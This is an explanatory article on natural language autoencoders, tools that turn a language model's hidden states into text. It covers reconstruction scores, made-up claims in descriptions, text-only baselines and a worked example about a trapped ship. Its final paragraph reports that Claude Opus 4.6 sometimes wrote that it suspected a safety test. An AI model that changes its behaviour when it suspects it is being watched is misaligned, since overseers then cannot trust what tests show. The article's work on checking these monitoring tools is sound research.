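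A description is too short to specify a state number by number. If the 4,096 numbers in a state were independent and Gaussian with equal variance, reaching an FVE of 0.7 would take at least 2,048 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 3,560 bits. A 150-token description contains at most about 2,550 bits, at 17 bits per token. Real states must therefore be much more regular, with most of their variation probably along relatively few directions, and a verbaliser can score well by describing those directions.

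The wording of a passage may have little effect on the score. If it accounts for 2% of the variance in a state, a description could reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.98 without conveying any of the wording. By Shannon's formula, that 2% could still carry about 60 bits in a state of 4,096 numbers, enough for 15 to 20 tokens of prose.

Much of a hidden state can be predicted from the most recent tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA that receives the states at 12 consecutive positions of Qwen3-8B and reconstructs the last one, with an FVE of about 0.8. They also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached 0.64. For a 200-token passage, a reconstructor could therefore recover most of the variance in the last state without the first 188 tokens.

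The 12-position NLA seems to have taken advantage of this. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline NLA, which reads a single state. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major problem so far, because this version did about as well as the baseline on most of their other tests and better at dating old books. But the copying shows that a high FVE can come largely from a few recent words.

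Conversely, a description can recover much of the text and still give a poor reconstruction. A description containing "The harbour froze in" but not "March" would have four of the five words right, yet the reconstructor would lack the token that most directly affects the last state. Only a perfect copy of the whole text guarantees the right state, because the original model can then recompute the state.

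Reconstruction can also improve during training while descriptions become less useful for some tasks. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became less useful for dating old books and for identifying the method behind a mathematical answer.

### How much of the passage do descriptions convey?

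Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims in the descriptions with the original texts. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about other details. Many of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a royal chronicle that the text did not mention. Rep2Text made similar errors.

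Some invented details are harder to explain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, includes a description of a couplet about a man and a carrot. It quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes and try to confirm findings by other methods.

More training doesn't necessarily make descriptions more accurate. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while the FVE rose to 0.70.

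The same experiment tested how much NLAs depend on the initial summaries. When researchers replaced these with false ones, the finished NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. The false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, which may account for much of the score. In a follow-up, the researchers started from the last 64 tokens of each text instead of a summary. The resulting NLA scored 0.67 and wrote invented passages, often with the right subject or tone. These experiments used a small model and relatively little training data, so NLAs for larger models may be less sensitive to their starting point. Even so, they show that NLAs can reach nearly the same score with very different rates of true claims.

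Rewarding accuracy directly seems to help. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was lower sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the states. But when they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes a similar change for Qwen3.6-27B that reduced false names without harming reconstruction, so in that model, at least, reconstruction didn't depend on the false names.

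### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies a state, not whether it explains the state correctly. They imagine a description that combines a list of words the state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", with the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list is enough to reconstruct the state, the claim could be false or missing without lowering the reconstruction score.

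The original paper offers some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Removing true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the effect was noisy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested one claim by changing the model's hidden state. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, and the description at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the description's rabbit-related words with mouse equivalents, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

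Šekrst and Geld reply that an edited word can select a different region of the space of states even if it misdescribes what the state does. They argue that the intervention supports the claim about rhyming, but the reconstruction score does not. This seems right, so each important claim needs its own test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise includes a case where the reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

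*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the difference between identifying a state and getting its details right. The study used an NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better matched a state. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

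The second result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with both guessing and a success rate above 70%. Denamganaï also assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Since NLAs make many false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false claims. Still, the contrast with 320 out of 320 shows that a description can clearly belong to one state even if its details are unreliable.

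### Could the answer come from the text alone?

Li and colleagues tested verbalisers on questions such as which currency a country uses. The verbaliser had to answer from the hidden states of a text that mentioned the country. For comparison, they gave the text to an ordinary copy of the model. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

| Model | LatentQA training, all positions | Patchscopes, one position | Text only |
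|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither verbaliser did better than the model given the text. A correct answer about the dollar may therefore show only that the states contain "United States", because the verbaliser can supply the currency from its own knowledge.

They also asked an ordinary Llama to answer from the text that their decoders had reconstructed from Llama's states. With all positions available, it averaged 0.64, the same as LatentQA. With one position, it averaged about 0.31, against 0.38 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes had a scoring advantage, because it inserted the state at each layer in turn and was marked correct if any of the resulting outputs contained the answer.

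A text-only baseline also depends on which model is given the text. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. Qwen usually did better with NLA descriptions of several positions than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions therefore included information that Qwen's states contained but that Qwen did not output when prompted. A capable model could infer much of this information from the text.

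### A 200-token passage and four sentences

Suppose a 200-token passage begins "The harbour froze in March, and the *Petrel* was trapped with a cargo of herring." The middle covers the weather and the crew without mentioning the ship's name or cargo again. The passage ends "By evening the ice had begun to crack, and the crew could hear the". A verbaliser receives only the state at that final "the" and writes:

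"The text breaks off after 'hear the', so a noun should follow. Ice is cracking while a crew listens. This is a historical account of a ship trapped in a frozen harbour. The ship is the *Petrel*, and its cargo is herring."

All four sentences are correct, but they are not equally good evidence that the state contains the passage.

| Claim | Simplest explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A noun should follow "hear the" | The last two tokens | Text-only baseline with the last 12 tokens |
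| Ice is cracking while a crew listens | The last 12 tokens | The same baseline |
| A ship is trapped in a frozen harbour | A guess from the ice and the crew | States from other passages about ice and crews |
| The ship is the *Petrel* | The first sentence | Change the name |
| The cargo is herring | The first sentence, or a guess from the subject | Change the cargo |

For the text-only baseline, the researcher gives an ordinary language model the last 12 tokens and asks for the same kind of description. If that model also writes about cracking ice and a trapped ship, those claims don't show that the state encodes anything from before those 12 tokens. The researcher should then repeat the test with the last 50 tokens and with a one-line summary of the subject.

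A mismatched state from a cookery article is too easy a control, as Denamganaï's result of 320 out of 320 shows. States from other stories about ships in ice are a stricter control. If the verbaliser writes "herring" for several of them regardless of what the ships carry, its correct answer here was probably a guess.

A correct detail is also stronger evidence when it is more surprising. Suppose a model that knows only the subject would guess that the cargo is herring one time in eight, and that the ship is named *Petrel* one time in a thousand. Getting the cargo right provides 3 bits of evidence, and getting the name right provides about 10. The correct name is much harder to explain by chance, unless the story is famous and the verbaliser knows it from training.

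The most direct test for a distant fact is to change it. The researcher replaces "herring" with a word that has the same number of tokens, such as "timber", so that later positions don't shift, and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. The two versions then share their last 12 tokens and nearly all of their subject matter. If the description changes from herring to timber, that information must have come through the state. With ten such pairs of passages, a verbaliser that guessed which version had which cargo would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts.

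Describing several positions also helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in descriptions of nearby tokens. But repeated claims aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring states reflect nearly the same text and the same verbaliser may make the same guess each time. If "*Petrel*" appears only in the description of the state at the ship's name, that doesn't establish whether the final state contains the name.

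### Confirmed and missing details

If the cargo in the description changes to match the swap, the state contains information about the cargo and this verbaliser can extract it. This doesn't show that the rest of the first sentence is recoverable, or that the model uses the cargo to predict the next word. Testing whether the model uses it would require an intervention like the one with the rabbit and the mouse.

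If the description omits the cargo, the state may still contain it. The verbaliser has limited space and, in an NLA, gets little reward for mentioning a detail that barely affects reconstruction. It may also fail to generate the right word, as results from Gong and colleagues suggest. Their method, Concept Lens, proposes candidate concepts and then scores how well each one matches a state. Across five models, the right concept was among the top ten in 23% to 62% of cases. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, that share rose to between 80% and 99%. The states had not changed, so many of the failures came from not proposing the concept.

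A detail's absence from the description is even weaker evidence about what the whole model can access. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks did not mention the suspicion. The model could still use attention to look up those remarks, just as it could look up "*Petrel*" in the first sentence even if the state at the final "the" contained no information about the name.
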